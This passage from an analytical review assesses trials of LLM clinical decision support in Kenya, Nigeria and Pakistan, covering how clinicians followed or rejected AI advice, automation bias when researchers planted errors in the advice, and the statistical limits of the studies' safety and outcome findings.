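| Safe and appropriate | 918 | 180 (20%) | 532 (58%) | 206 (22%) |
| Neutral | 40 | 6 (15%) | 25 (62%) | 9 (22%) |
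| Unsafe or inappropriate | 42 | 9 (21%) | 16 (38%) | 17 (40%) |

Clinicians fully followed unsafe advice about as often as sound advice. But they rejected unsafe advice more often (40% compared with 22%), so they had some ability to tell the two apart. The rates for unsafe advice are rough because only 42 alerts were unsafe.

The panel considered 71.6% of the clinicians' responses to the tool's advice unjustified. It considered 92% of decisions to follow the advice fully justified, compared with 15% of decisions to follow it partly and 8% of decisions to ignore it. At least 634 of the 716 unjustified responses were failures to follow sound advice fully. Under-reliance was more common than over-reliance mainly because the tool gave much more good advice than bad.

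When the advice was unsafe, clinicians followed it at least partly in 25 of 42 cases. A model that gave unsafe advice more often would probably cause them to make many more mistakes.

The 71.6% figure may also overstate how badly the clinicians behaved. Most of the unjustified responses were partial compliance. A clinician might change a drug as advised but skip a suggested blood test because the patient could not afford it, and that reason may never appear in the record. Patients paid cash in about 44% of the visits in Korom and colleagues' comparison. Advice can also be safe but not worth following. Njeri, the clinical officer who credited the tool with helping her catch a heart defect, told NPR that its recommendations were helpful about half the time and rarely wrong.

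When the panel judged clinicians' decisions to ignore the tool, it considered more than whether the tool's advice was right. Clinicians ignored 26 pieces of advice that the panel had rated neutral or unsafe, but the panel approved only 18 of all their decisions to ignore an alert. It must therefore have disapproved of at least eight decisions to ignore advice it had not considered sound, probably because the clinician's own plan was also poor.

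This review covered only red alerts, so it excluded visits in which the tool showed a green tick even though the clinician had made a serious mistake. Clinicians are most likely to rely too much on AI Consult in those visits, by taking the tick as reassurance and looking no further.

### Why treatment failure did not clearly fall

The simplest explanation, which the trial cannot rule out, is that the tool does not affect short-term recovery. Alastair Denniston, a co-author, told the University of Birmingham that much of primary care deals with illnesses that pass without treatment. A better treatment plan for a cold, for example, makes little difference to how the patient feels two weeks later.

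The data are also compatible with a modest benefit. The adjusted estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. Agweyu and colleagues had planned the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, from 2% to 1%, which is a very large effect for software that comments on notes. The main analysis makes a halving unlikely. Bilal Mateen, a senior author and PATH's chief AI officer, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 patients. While the trial was under way, its sponsors commissioned calculations for a larger study but decided not to extend the trial.

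Agweyu and colleagues attribute the limited precision partly to a lower event rate than they had expected. For treatment failure, this is hard to reconcile with their plan, which assumed a rate of 2% in the control arm, because the observed rate was 2.0%. The trial was too small because it was designed to detect an implausibly large benefit.

They also suggest that Penda's care was already good enough to leave little room for improvement. Penda audits its clinicians and gives them regular feedback, so the same tool might do more in a weaker clinic. This explanation may well hold for patient outcomes, since better clinical decisions may not have changed how many patients recovered within two weeks. It is less convincing for the decisions themselves, because the panel objected to most of the responses to red alerts and the doctors in the earlier comparison had found plenty of errors.

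Contamination between the arms could have hidden some of the benefit, because clinicians with and without the tool worked in the same buildings and could discuss cases. A configuration error also briefly gave some control clinicians access to AI Consult, which led to 45 recorded violations. Excluding the affected patients left the odds ratio at 0.77, so the error itself had little effect on the estimate.

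Earlier exposure to the tool may have mattered more. Penda's rollout of version 2 ended on 18 April 2025, four days before the trial began. About half of Penda's clinicians had used the tool in that rollout, so many of those in the control arm had probably just spent weeks using it. If the drop in their red alerts over those weeks reflected real learning, they would have brought that skill to the trial and narrowed the difference between the arms. Agweyu and colleagues do not discuss this possibility.

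The benefits of treating high blood pressure or diabetes may take years to appear, so fourteen days is too short to see them. But longer follow-up would help only if AI Consult changed the care of these patients, and it did not lead to more diagnoses or more treatment. The case for longer follow-up is stronger for errors that cause problems a few weeks later, such as treating an infection with the wrong drug.

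The model was another limitation. GPT-4o was already no longer OpenAI's most capable model for health questions when Korom's team published the earlier comparison in July 2025. A newer model might notice problems that GPT-4o missed, or raise fewer alerts that clinicians consider a waste of time. It could not make red alerts much sounder, since the panel already approved of 92% of them. More of the potential benefit was lost when clinicians read good advice and did not act on it, which a better model would not necessarily fix.

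The evidence favours a small benefit or none over a large one that the trial missed. Clinicians followed little of the tool's sound advice, which is a good reason to think it could help more, but the better-rated notes are not evidence that it already does.

### No safety signal

Agweyu and colleagues call the tool safe in their abstract, but warn in their discussion that the lack of a difference between the arms does not show that the two were equally safe.

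The trial recorded 27 hospital admissions and six deaths. Reviewers concluded that the tool had caused none of them. Among the analysed patients, 14 in the AI arm (0.3%) and 17 in the control arm (0.4%) died or went to hospital. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.77 (confidence interval 0.30 to 1.94), so the data are compatible with anything from a 70% reduction in the odds of these events to nearly double the odds.

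A rare harm could easily go unnoticed in numbers this small. If the tool caused one extra hospital admission per 1,000 patients, the AI arm would have had about five more admissions, well within the range of chance. Across Penda's 400,000 visits a year, the same rate would mean 400 more admissions. To show that the tool was acceptably safe, the researchers would have needed a non-inferiority margin for serious harm, like the one Tan's team set for treatment failure in Tanzania, but they did not set one.

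Reviewing serious events individually may miss some kinds of harm. Reviewers can recognise when the tool recommended a dangerous drug and the clinician prescribed it, but it is much harder to judge whether a clinician would have examined a child more carefully if the screen had not shown a green tick. Only a comparison of the two arms can reveal that kind of harm, and the trial had too few serious events for its comparison to do so.

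Kenya's medical device regulator, the Pharmacy and Poisons Board, decided that AI Consult was outside its remit. Nicholas Okumu, a surgeon and AI researcher at Kenyatta National Hospital who was not involved in the trial, told NPR that even approved AI can cause harm, "so oversight has to stay active."

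## Nigeria: AI advice checked by on-site doctors and laboratory tests

Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) studied community health extension workers (CHEWs) in Kano, a large city in northern Nigeria. Their paper, *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, compares the care plans that CHEWs wrote before and after reading an LLM's comments. The researchers checked both plans against the judgement of a doctor who had examined and treated the same patient, and against laboratory tests for three common conditions. In Nairobi, the physicians who rated AI Consult's effect on care had read notes about patients they had never met.

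EHA Clinics, a private provider, runs the two clinics in the study. CHEWs see most patients at one clinic and doctors see most at the other, and both clinics use the same laboratory. Twenty-one CHEWs and eight doctors took part between 30 January and 26 May 2025. The study excluded emergencies, injuries, births and routine check-ups, according to a trial listing on Syfrah. The Gates Foundation and the World Bank funded the study, and one of the five researchers works for EHA Clinics.

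### One visit in Kano

A patient with a fever first sees a CHEW, who takes a history, does a simple examination and writes a plan. The plan is conditional because there are no test results yet. For example, it might include a malaria test, and a malaria drug only if the test is positive. For ethical reasons, the CHEW doesn't carry out the plan or tell the patient what the illness might be.

The CHEW then sends the note to the LLM through the electronic record. The researchers had instructed the model to act as a senior doctor and begin with two or three short, practical sentences. They also listed the seven tests the clinic could do, ruled out imaging, and told the model to recommend tests only when they were critical. The team had worked on this problem in an earlier pilot, which McPeak, Sautmann and colleagues (2024) describe in *An LLM's Medical Testing Recommendations in a Nigerian Clinic*.

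One sample reply concerned a CHEW's plan to give naproxen, a painkiller that can raise blood pressure, to a patient with a painful leg joint and a blood pressure of 163/107. The model advised measuring the pressure again, treating it if it was still high, and reconsidering the naproxen. The CHEW could accept or ignore such advice, and the record kept the plans from before and after it was given.

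Next, the patient sees a doctor and repeats the whole story. The doctor examines the patient, orders tests and gives treatment. Before the patient leaves, research staff offer any of the three study tests that fit the symptoms and the doctor has not already ordered. The doctor gets those results that evening or the next day, updates the record, and then rates the CHEW's two plans, labelled A and B in random order. The doctor must rate plan A before seeing plan B.

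Abaluck's trial registration (2025), *Can Feedback from a Large Language Model Improve Health Care Quality?*, lists the model as o1-mini, a small OpenAI model from September 2024, but the World Bank's *Reproducibility package for Can LLMs Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (2025) lists it as GPT-4. The registration is probably right, since it specifies the exact version. World Bank analysts reran the study's code and reproduced its results, although outsiders cannot freely download the data.

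### Two plans for the same patient

A difficult illness or a careless community health extension worker (CHEW) affects both of a patient's plans, so the researchers can attribute the difference between the plans to the advice. Comparing two plans for the same patient requires far fewer patients to detect small effects than a trial that compares separate groups.

A before-and-after design like this one can overstate the benefit if CHEWs take less care over a plan they expect to revise. It can also understate the benefit if CHEWs learn from the advice on one patient and write a better first plan for the next.

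For the first few weeks, a fault in the record system labelled every unassisted plan "A", so the doctors always rated it first. Once the labels were random, doctors were 7 percentage points less likely to judge the plan they saw first to be the less harmful of the two. The LLM's advice changed the same measure by only 3 points. In the early weeks, the assisted plan would have had an unfair advantage because it always came second.

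The researchers corrected the fault by 25 February and discarded the doctors' earlier ratings, which reduced the sample for this part of the study from 660 visits to 491. They kept all 660 visits for the laboratory results and for direct comparisons between plans, which the labels did not affect. The main analyses of the ratings cover only 450 of the 491 visits. The study's *Replication Package* (2025) describes a server failure that lost some survey data, which may explain why the other 41 are missing.

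Doctors were also asked to guess which plan the LLM had influenced. When they guessed, they were right 58% of the time, so the blinding was imperfect. They tended to favour the plan they believed the LLM had influenced. Any bias from this would have made the advice look better, so it can't explain the weak results.

### CHEWs' changes and opinions

After reading the advice, CHEWs changed their prescriptions in 54% of visits, their diagnoses in 41% and their tests in 33%. In 95% of visits, they said the advice had helped them give better care.

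The community health extension workers (CHEWs) reported a medical error in the LLM's advice in only 0.5% of visits, but 10 of the 18 surveyed at the end of their time in the study agreed that it had made errors. Busy staff may have avoided reporting errors during visits because they had to write an explanation for each one. Eight of the 18 also found the advice too wordy, even though the LLM had been instructed to be brief. Almost all the CHEWs still wanted to use it again.

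### The on-site doctors' ratings

Doctors found treatment errors in about 64% of the plans that CHEWs wrote without help, but the LLM's advice improved the plans very little.

| On-site doctor's finding | Plans before advice | Change after advice |
|---|---|---|
| Any treatment error | 64% | −0.9 points |
| Would cause short-term harm | 52% | −1.8 points |
| Would raise the risk of long-term harm | 8.6% | −0.9 points |
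| Missing diagnosis | 43% | 0.0 points |
| Incorrect or unnecessary diagnosis | 19% | +0.2 points |
| Missing drug | 38% | −2.5 points |
| Incorrect or unnecessary drug | 21% | +0.4 points |
| Missing care instructions | 41% | −2.2 points |
| Tests unlikely to be useful, per 100 patients | 8.0 | +2.2 |

Only the changes in missing drugs, missing instructions and useless tests were statistically significant. The model was therefore slightly better at adding what the CHEW had forgotten than at removing what the patient didn't need.

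The 95% confidence interval for the change in treatment errors runs from a fall of about 4 percentage points to a rise of about 2, which rules out a large benefit. A fall of 4 points from 64% would be a relative reduction of 6%, less than half the reduction that reviewers of notes found in Nairobi.

The doctors also estimated how much healthy time a patient would lose under each of the CHEW's plans compared with the doctor's own. They used a scale with worked examples from the analysis plan attached to the registration (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2025). On this scale, an adult loses two and a half hours of healthy life from a needless antibiotic for a cold, nine weeks from untreated malaria without complications, and 23 years from the wrong antibiotics for septic shock. Patients would have lost an average of 42 days under the unassisted plans. The advice reduced that by six days, but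 the margin of error was about 29 days in either direction, because a few very dangerous plans can dominate such an average.

For this reason, the researchers had chosen simpler main outcomes. One was whether a plan's expected harm was high enough to place it among the worst 5% of unassisted plans. Abaluck and colleagues write that the advice reduced these severe errors by 1.1 percentage points, a borderline result, but their detailed results show a reduction of 0.9 points, which is not significant. Either figure amounts to four or five plans out of 450. If the effect is real, it could matter more than all the small changes in the table, but confirming it would require a much larger study.

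The team also compared the CHEWs' plans directly with the doctors'. Before the advice, 81% of the CHEWs' plans included a drug the doctor did not prescribe, and 66% lacked one the doctor did. Neither share changed by more than 1.4 percentage points after the advice. The doctors complained of unnecessary or missing drugs much less often, so they evidently accepted many plans that differed from their own.

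### Tests for malaria, urinary infection and anaemia

Because a doctor's opinion can be wrong, the researchers also used tests to check for three conditions. They offered a malaria test to anyone with a fever in the past 24 hours, a urine test to women and girls aged seven or over with symptoms of a urinary infection, and a blood test to adults with possible signs of anaemia, such as weeks of tiredness. They assumed that patients without relevant symptoms did not have the condition, and left out those who needed a test but did not have one, often because they refused.

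| | Malaria | Urinary infection | Anaemia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a known result | 575 | 354 | 449 |
| Patients with the condition | 15 | 15 | 49 |
| **Tests for patients without the condition** | | | |
| CHEW before advice | 300 | 25 | 37 |
| CHEW after advice | 278 | 38 | 60 |
| Doctor | 129 | 11 | 16 |
| **Cases the tests would have found** | | | |
| CHEW before advice | 13 | 2 | 4 |
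| CHEW after advice | 12 | 3 | 5 |
| Doctor | 9 | 3 | 4 |

After the advice, CHEWs planned fewer malaria tests that would have come back negative, but more such tests for the other two conditions. They would have found one fewer case of malaria and one more case of each of the other conditions, so detection did not improve.

The model's advice was to make sure the malaria test was positive before starting treatment, but the CHEW deleted the test and left the malaria drug in the plan. The model therefore did not cause the loss of the malaria case.

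Abaluck and colleagues counted 30 fewer malaria tests after the advice, of which 22 were negative, one was positive and seven had no result. They nevertheless write that the advice removed 30 negative tests.

The researchers' instructions to the model may explain part of the shift. These said to recommend a malaria test only if nothing else explained the fever, and an anaemia test for chronic tiredness, dizziness or breathlessness. A model that followed both rules would tend to remove malaria tests and add anaemia tests. A clinic that wanted a different balance could try changing the rules before changing the model.

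Abaluck and colleagues take the low yield of the extra anaemia tests as a sign of poor diagnostic accuracy, but there were too few tests to support this conclusion. One of the 27 added tests was positive (3.7%), while 11% of all the adults with a known result had anaemia. Only 24 of the added tests had a result, and if the model had picked those 24 patients at random, the chance of finding no more than one case would still have been about 25%. The data therefore don't show that the model chose patients worse than chance, though nothing suggests it chose better.

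The advice reduced planned malaria testing mostly in the first weeks. Subtracting the later visits from the full sample shows that, before 25 February, CHEWs planned a malaria test for 66% of patients without advice and 55% with it. From then on, the figures were 50% and 49%. CHEWs may have learned from the advice to order fewer tests, which would have left less for the LLM to correct. However, the doctors' testing rate also fell, from 32% to 21%, so the patients or the season had probably changed too. New CHEWs, who would have had no earlier advice to learn from, also rotated into the study.

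The CHEWs' habit of testing freely for malaria may have served patients better than the doctors' restraint, even in the dry season, when malaria is uncommon. The CHEWs' unassisted plans would have found four more cases than the doctors' plans, but with 171 more negative tests, or about 43 per extra case. If a malaria test costs about as much as the 50-cent urine test, that is roughly $21 for each extra case, plus staff time. This seems a reasonable price when, on the team's own scale, a patient with untreated malaria loses nine weeks of healthy life.

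The advice also had no clear effect on treatment for the three conditions. Before seeing it, CHEWs would have treated 7.4% of cases wrongly, either by not giving the right drug to a patient who needed one or by giving a drug to a patient who didn't. The advice reduced this by 0.4 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. Most CHEWs had made treatment depend on a positive test, so their unnecessary tests seldom led to unnecessary drugs.

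### Academic doctors who read the notes

Three academic doctors from a university and a teaching hospital in Kano also rated some of the plans several months after the visits. They had four years of postgraduate training in family and community medicine. For each of 59 patients, two of them reviewed the CHEW's two plans, the on-site doctor's notes and the test results, without knowing which plan was which.

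| Finding for the same 59 patients | Academic doctors | On-site doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Plans with an error before advice | 63% | 93% |
| Change after advice | −15.8 points | −3.6 points |
| Change in plans with a risk of long-term harm | −8.4 points | −6.5 points |

Only the two changes in the academic doctors' column are statistically significant. The academic doctors were also much more likely to consider the assisted plan the less harmful of the two, while the on-site doctors had no clear preference.

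Abaluck and colleagues reviewed the cases and traced much of the disagreement to patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The LLM often led CHEWs to act on the condition. The academic doctors thought this would improve the patients' health considerably, while the on-site doctors expected less benefit.

The academic doctors had more training and may have known more about the strokes and heart disease that high blood pressure causes years later. If they were right, the tool improved care in a way that the on-site doctors underrated. But the on-site doctors had talked to the patients, and may have known that a patient who came about a painful knee did not want to take tablets for life, or could not keep it up.

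The clinic's priorities could also have influenced the ratings. The researchers instructed the model to address high blood pressure only if the patient had signs of severe heart disease, "as it is a low priority". If the on-site doctors shared this view, they would have given a plan little credit for treating high blood pressure. Some of the model's most valued advice also went beyond its instructions, as in the sample reply about naproxen.

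Another explanation is that assessing plans from written notes favours the tool, as it may have done in Nairobi. This probably applies less in Kano, because the academic doctors could compare the CHEW's plans with the on-site doctor's own notes. The researchers also had GPT-5, a later OpenAI model, rate the harm in all 450 pairs of plans. Its ratings showed short-term harm in 96% of the unassisted plans and only 1 percentage point less in the assisted ones. That difference could be due to chance, so assessment from notes does not always favour the tool.

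The researchers chose the 59 patients because the on-site doctor had judged the unassisted plan very harmful or had rated the two plans very differently, so the reduction of 15.8 points cannot be applied to ordinary visits. With so few patients, the on-site doctors' ratings are also compatible with a reduction of up to 13 points, so the two groups may have disagreed less about errors than they appear to. There is stronger evidence that they disagreed about which plan was less harmful.

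*Evaluating Frontline Health Workers' Responses to Patient Inquiries* (Munnee, Malumi and colleagues, 2026) can't separate these explanations because the study included no patient examinations. It compared the answers that Nigerian health workers gave with and without ChatGPT-3.5, and Munnee and colleagues conclude that the model made the answers more accurate, empathetic and trustworthy. Expert readers also liked the CHEWs' notes in Kano, but the doctors who had met the patients saw little difference.

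### Which recommendations CHEWs followed

The LLM recommended an average of 3.75 changes per visit, and CHEWs followed about a third of them. To find out whether the CHEWs chose well, the researchers used GPT-5 to label whether each recommendation would move the plan closer to or further from the on-site doctor's. About 53% would have moved it closer and 35% further away. The rest would have done neither, for example by replacing one drug the doctor hadn't prescribed with another.

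CHEWs followed 37% of the recommendations that agreed with the doctor's plan and 34% of those that did not. If that plan is the reference standard, they were barely better at telling good advice from bad than if they had chosen at random.

The overall figures hide some differences, which the counts by type of recommendation make clear:

| Type of recommendation | Closer to doctor's plan, per 100 visits | Share followed | Further from doctor's plan, per 100 visits | Share followed |
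|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | 49 | 52% | 43 | 35% |
| Tests | 37 | 48% | 49 | 45% |
| Care advice | 36 | 34% | 16 | 11% |
| History and examination | 73 | 24% | 22 | 23% |

CHEWs were fairly good at picking out the good recommendations about drugs and care advice, but had little success with those about tests. They seldom followed suggestions to ask another question or examine the patient again, perhaps because this took more effort than editing a prescription. Over a third of the good recommendations were of this kind, which lowered the share of good advice they followed overall. The totals of 37% and 34% therefore somewhat understate their judgement.

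The weakness on tests is consistent with the laboratory results. More than half of the model's directional recommendations about tests went against the doctor's plan, and CHEWs followed them almost as readily as the others. Having a person review the model's advice provides little protection when that person can't tell which test a patient needs, and the CHEWs had asked for the model's help with such decisions.

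These figures depend heavily on GPT-5's labels. By those labels, for every 100 visits, CHEWs made about 10 more drug changes towards the doctor's plan than away from it. But when the researchers compared the lists of drugs directly, they found that for every 100 patients, the revised plans included about five more drugs that the doctor had not prescribed and omitted only one fewer drug that the doctor had prescribed. Some changes that GPT-5 counted as improvements may have been changes to doses, which do not alter the list.

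An earlier count, which Sautmann, Abaluck and colleagues presented in September 2025 and called preliminary, was much less favourable to the model. The CHEW's plan differed from the doctor's in an average of 3.7 ways per visit. The LLM made a relevant suggestion about fewer than 10% of these differences, and CHEWs acted on it for only 3%. In the published count, the model made about two good recommendations per visit. Both counts suggest that better choices by the CHEWs among the model's suggestions would have helped, but the earlier one implies that they could not have helped much, because the model rarely mentioned what the doctor would have done differently.

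### Advice based on the doctor's findings

Some of the model's poor advice may have come from gaps in the CHEWs' notes. To test this, the researchers built a new note for each patient that combined the symptoms and examination findings from the doctor's note with the CHEW's diagnosis and plan. They then ran the model again with the same instructions.

Better information improved the model's advice about tests. Test recommendations that agreed with the doctor's rose from 37 to 47 per 100 visits, and those that disagreed fell from 49 to 42. Its advice about drugs and general care hardly changed. Across all types of advice, the model still made more than one recommendation per visit that would have moved the plan away from the doctor's.

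By this test, missing information therefore explains only a small part of the problem. The test may overstate even that part, because doctors tend to write down the findings that support their own diagnosis. Their notes could bring the model's advice closer to their plan without being more complete.

It could also understate the effect, because the new notes still contained the CHEW's diagnosis. A model that reads "malaria" may comment on the treatment of malaria even if the symptoms suggest another illness. The doctors' notes also had gaps. A stronger test would give the model a recording of the whole consultation and no diagnosis. CHEWs never saw the improved advice, so the rerun did not show whether they would have followed it.

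### The patients, the CHEWs and the doctors

The CHEWs knew that they were not treating anyone and that researchers would study their plans. In ordinary practice, patients who ask for injections and the clinic's need to sell drugs encourage overtreatment, but the CHEWs had no such patients and no reason to sell drugs. Their unassisted prescribing may therefore have been more careful than usual, leaving fewer needless drugs for the LLM to remove. With no patient at risk, they may also have accepted or ignored advice more casually than in real care.

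The CHEWs also worked unusually slowly, each seeing between 25 and 40 patients in the whole study. *One health worker. More than 50 households. No backup* (Bergeron, 2026) describes Jamilu Sani, a health worker in the rural state of Katsina who sees more than 30 patients in a day and often has to decide alone. Someone in that position has less time to read advice but probably needs it more. Sautmann and colleagues also point out that CHEWs at EHA Clinics are better trained than most.

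Many of the patients were outside a CHEW's usual range, and in 77% of visits the CHEW would have referred the patient to a doctor. For these patients, the most important decision was whether to refer them, and a good referral makes a flawed prescription matter much less. The analysis plan included a test of whether the LLM improved referral decisions and a separate analysis of the patients CHEWs should treat themselves, but the published paper reports neither. PATH's *CHEWA* (2025) describes another Nigerian study, which aims to find out whether an LLM voice assistant for CHEWs can reduce unnecessary referrals.

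The World Bank's version of *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* concludes that LLM support for frontline workers is "not yet a public health priority" in poorer countries. Two private clinics in one city are too narrow a sample to justify that conclusion. The study also ran outside the malaria season and used a small model that much stronger ones have since replaced. A newer model might make fewer poor recommendations, but CHEWs would still have to act on the good ones.

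The doctors were not a perfect standard either. Their test orders would have missed six of the 15 malaria cases and 45 of the 49 patients with anaemia. They agreed with the academic doctors hardly more often than chance on whether a plan would cause short-term harm. Abaluck and colleagues cite a large Nigerian trial in which adding a doctor to a public clinic improved care and patients' health, so doctors' plans are probably better than CHEWs' plans on average. But an LLM that correctly disagreed with the doctor would have lost marks in this study. The researchers had considered repeating their main analysis without the patients whose doctor had made a serious mistake. The academic doctors reviewed only 59 visits and found such mistakes in two.

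## Pakistan: doctors given deliberately wrong AI advice

In Kano, researchers judged the LLM's advice by comparing it with a doctor's plan, which could itself be wrong. Researchers who plant the errors themselves know which advice is wrong, but giving deliberately wrong advice to a clinician who is treating a real patient would be unethical. The two Pakistani trials therefore used vignettes and are not field studies. One planted errors in the AI's advice, and the other compared doctors with and without AI. Ihsan Qazi, a computer scientist at Lahore University of Management Sciences (LUMS), led both.

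### Errors in three cases out of six

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial that ran from June to August 2025. The 44 participants were doctors from several Pakistani institutions who had completed 20 hours of training on what LLMs can and cannot do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six cases, with access to ordinary reference sources and optional advice from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the doctors got the model's advice unaltered, while for the other half the researchers had inserted errors into the advice on three of the six cases.

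The trial's registry entry, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, describes the errors as subtle but clinically significant, and says trained doctors should be able to identify them. Bihorac (2026), in *When you work with intelligent machines*, gives an example. A 55-year-old woman had trouble swallowing, drooping eyelids and weakness that worsened through the day. Her blood contained antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a treatable disease that disrupts signals from nerves to muscles. The altered advice suggested ALS, a fatal disease of the nerve cells that control movement. It cited an electromyogram, a test of the muscles' electrical activity, but a doctor who reread the case could have noticed that it included no such test.

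For each case, doctors listed three possible diagnoses with the findings for and against each, chose the most likely one, and proposed up to three next steps. Three other doctors scored the answers without knowing which group each came from.

| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
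| Top-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

The trial was small but found a large effect. *Trust or Verify?* (AEA RCT Registry, 2025) planned to recruit 25 doctors per group, enough to detect a difference of 8 points.

The scores in the table are averages over all six cases, so they understate the harm from a single wrong recommendation. If both groups did equally well on the three cases without errors, the adjusted loss in the other three was 28 points, and the average reasoning score in those cases was about 62%. Consulting ChatGPT was also optional, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants in each group did so. The loss among doctors who read the wrong advice was therefore probably larger.

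### A comparison with good advice

The 14-point difference is between doctors whose AI advice was sound throughout and doctors whose AI advice was wrong half the time. Because both groups had AI, the difference does not show whether the second group would have done better without it.

In *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?*, a summary of a talk, lead researcher Qazi (2026) incorrectly states that accuracy fell by 14 points "relative to unassisted physicians". The trial had no unassisted physicians, and the fall was relative to doctors who got good advice. If good advice had raised doctors' scores by 20 points, for example, those who got the flawed set would still have scored 6 points higher than without AI.

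### Trained doctors with and without GPT-4o

The companion trial, published in *Nature Health*, measured the effect of giving doctors access to AI. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports that the team randomised 60 doctors who had taken AI training, of whom 58 finished. Both groups could use conventional resources, and one could also use GPT-4o. Each doctor had 75 minutes for up to six cases. Akhtar (2025), in *Diagnostic Reasoning With and Without AI Support*, registered the same scoring scheme that the planted-error trial later used.

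Doctors with GPT-4o averaged 71.4%, compared with 42.6% for those without it. The adjusted gain was 27.5 points (22.8 to 32.2). Both groups took about ten minutes per case.

GPT-4o alone scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors who could consult it. The doctors must either have not used some of its good advice, as happened in Nairobi, or have asked questions that drew worse answers than the model gave when working alone.

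According to LUMS, doctors who had AI outperformed the AI alone in 31% of cases, which Qazi attributes to warning signs and details of the patient's situation that the model seems to have missed. This is not evidence that access to AI made doctors worse in any of the cases. Testing that would require comparing them with the doctors who had only conventional resources, who did much worse on average.

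### How much wrong advice would cancel the gain

Together, the two trials allow a rough estimate of how often advice could be wrong before doctors would do as well without it. Let *G* be the gain from good advice, compared with no AI, and *L* the loss when wrong advice replaces good advice. If a share *p* of the advice is wrong,

Average gain = *G* − *p* × *L*

The gain disappears when *p* = *G* / *L*. The companion trial gives *G* = 27.5 points. The planted-error trial gives *L* = 28 points, because a loss of 14 points over six cases came from errors in three of them. The break-even rate is therefore

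27.5 / 28 ≈ 98%

Taken literally, the arithmetic implies that doctors would benefit from a model that was wrong in nearly every case. It is only an illustration, and it depends on assumptions that are unlikely to hold.

The most doubtful assumption is that *G* and *L* can be combined even though they come from different trials. Doctors given flawed advice in one trial scored 73.3%, slightly more than doctors given ordinary advice in the other, so the planted-error trial must have had easier cases or better doctors. Its doctors would probably have scored well above 42.6% without AI. They would then have had less to gain from good advice, and the break-even rate would be lower.

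The formula also assumes that an error in one case does not affect the next, and that doctors would keep trusting a model that was usually wrong, when in reality they would stop consulting it. It counts all of GPT-4o's unaltered advice as good, although some was probably wrong, so the gain from good advice may be larger than 27.5 points. Even if these assumptions held, the break-even rate would be uncertain because the trials' margins of error are wide. The smallest plausible gain and the largest plausible loss give a break-even rate of 58%. With the largest gain and the smallest loss, doctors would benefit even if all the advice were wrong.

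Two American studies show how much the effect of AI advice depends on how well doctors do unaided. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, found that GPT-4 raised doctors' scores by only 2 points, a difference that could be due to chance. A 2023 study led by Sarah Jabbour tested 457 clinicians on cases of acute respiratory failure. It is more useful here because it measured the same clinicians without AI, with an ordinary AI model and with a deliberately biased one. McKnight's Senior Living reports that their accuracy was 73.0% unaided, 2.9 points higher with the ordinary model and 11.3 points lower with the biased one. Accuracy was therefore 14.2 points lower with the biased model than with the ordinary one.

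| Source of the figures | Gain from ordinary advice | Loss when wrong advice replaces it | Break-even rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both Pakistani trials | 27.5 points | 28 points | 98% |
| Goh's gain, Pakistani loss | 2 points | 28 points | 7% |
| Jabbour's study | 2.9 points | 14.2 points | 20% |

The row for Jabbour's study is the most trustworthy because both figures come from the same people and the same kind of case. But the software in that study analysed chest X-rays and made systematic errors, so 20% is not a safety limit for an LLM adviser either. The 20% also cannot be compared directly with the 7.8% of replies in Nairobi that contained potentially harmful advice, because those replies were not necessarily wrong throughout.

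Similar changes in score can also differ in how much they matter to patients. A doctor can gain points by listing more findings or a sensible extra test, and lose a similar number by mistaking a treatable disease for a fatal one. A clinic that most wants to avoid disasters should therefore accept fewer errors than a calculation based on average scores would allow.

### Whether training prevents automation bias

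Doctors in the planted-error trial lost 14 points when given wrong advice, despite 20 hours of training. The trial cannot show whether the training reduced this loss, because all the doctors were trained.

The companion trial has the same limitation. Qazi's talk summary credits the 27.5-point gain to "a structured AI literacy intervention", and LUMS calls training essential for safe adoption. But both groups had taken the course, and the researchers randomised access to GPT-4o. Goh's American doctors had no such course and gained far less. Training could explain the difference, but so could the Pakistani doctors' low unaided scores, equally well, because they left much more room for improvement.

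Other evidence on training is no stronger. In *Effectiveness of Informed AI Use on Clinical Competence*, general practitioners and internists scored higher on clinical scenarios after an AI course, when they could use AI, than before it. There was no control group, so the improvement could have come from the tool and not the course. Higher overall scores also don't show that the doctors had become better at rejecting bad advice. A Chinese trial planned for July to September 2026 was designed to test the effects of both LLM access and training in 240 rural doctors. Its course, described in Tundra Space's *Large Language Model Assistance for Clinical Decision-Making Among Rural Physicians*, covers verification and when doctors should not rely on an LLM. There is no mention of planted errors in the trial's description, however, so the trial may measure average performance better than automation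 bias.

Learning to check a model's sources may not be enough. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) tested 46 physicians, whose accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with an LLM. When the model's advice came with a supporting citation, they adopted correct advice more often (77% against 34%) but resisted wrong advice less often (35% against 92%). The physicians themselves judged whether a source was supportive, so some may have rated it that way because they already believed the answer. But the made-up electromyogram in the Pakistani case shows how apparent evidence can make a wrong diagnosis seem better supported.

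Qazi's team has since tried warning doctors at the moment they read the advice. For *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 trained doctors six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three. Half also saw the model's general accuracy on benchmarks, plus an accuracy rating and a traffic light for each case. Each rating averaged assessments by three LLMs from different families. The doctors who saw this information scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (1.4 to 13.9).

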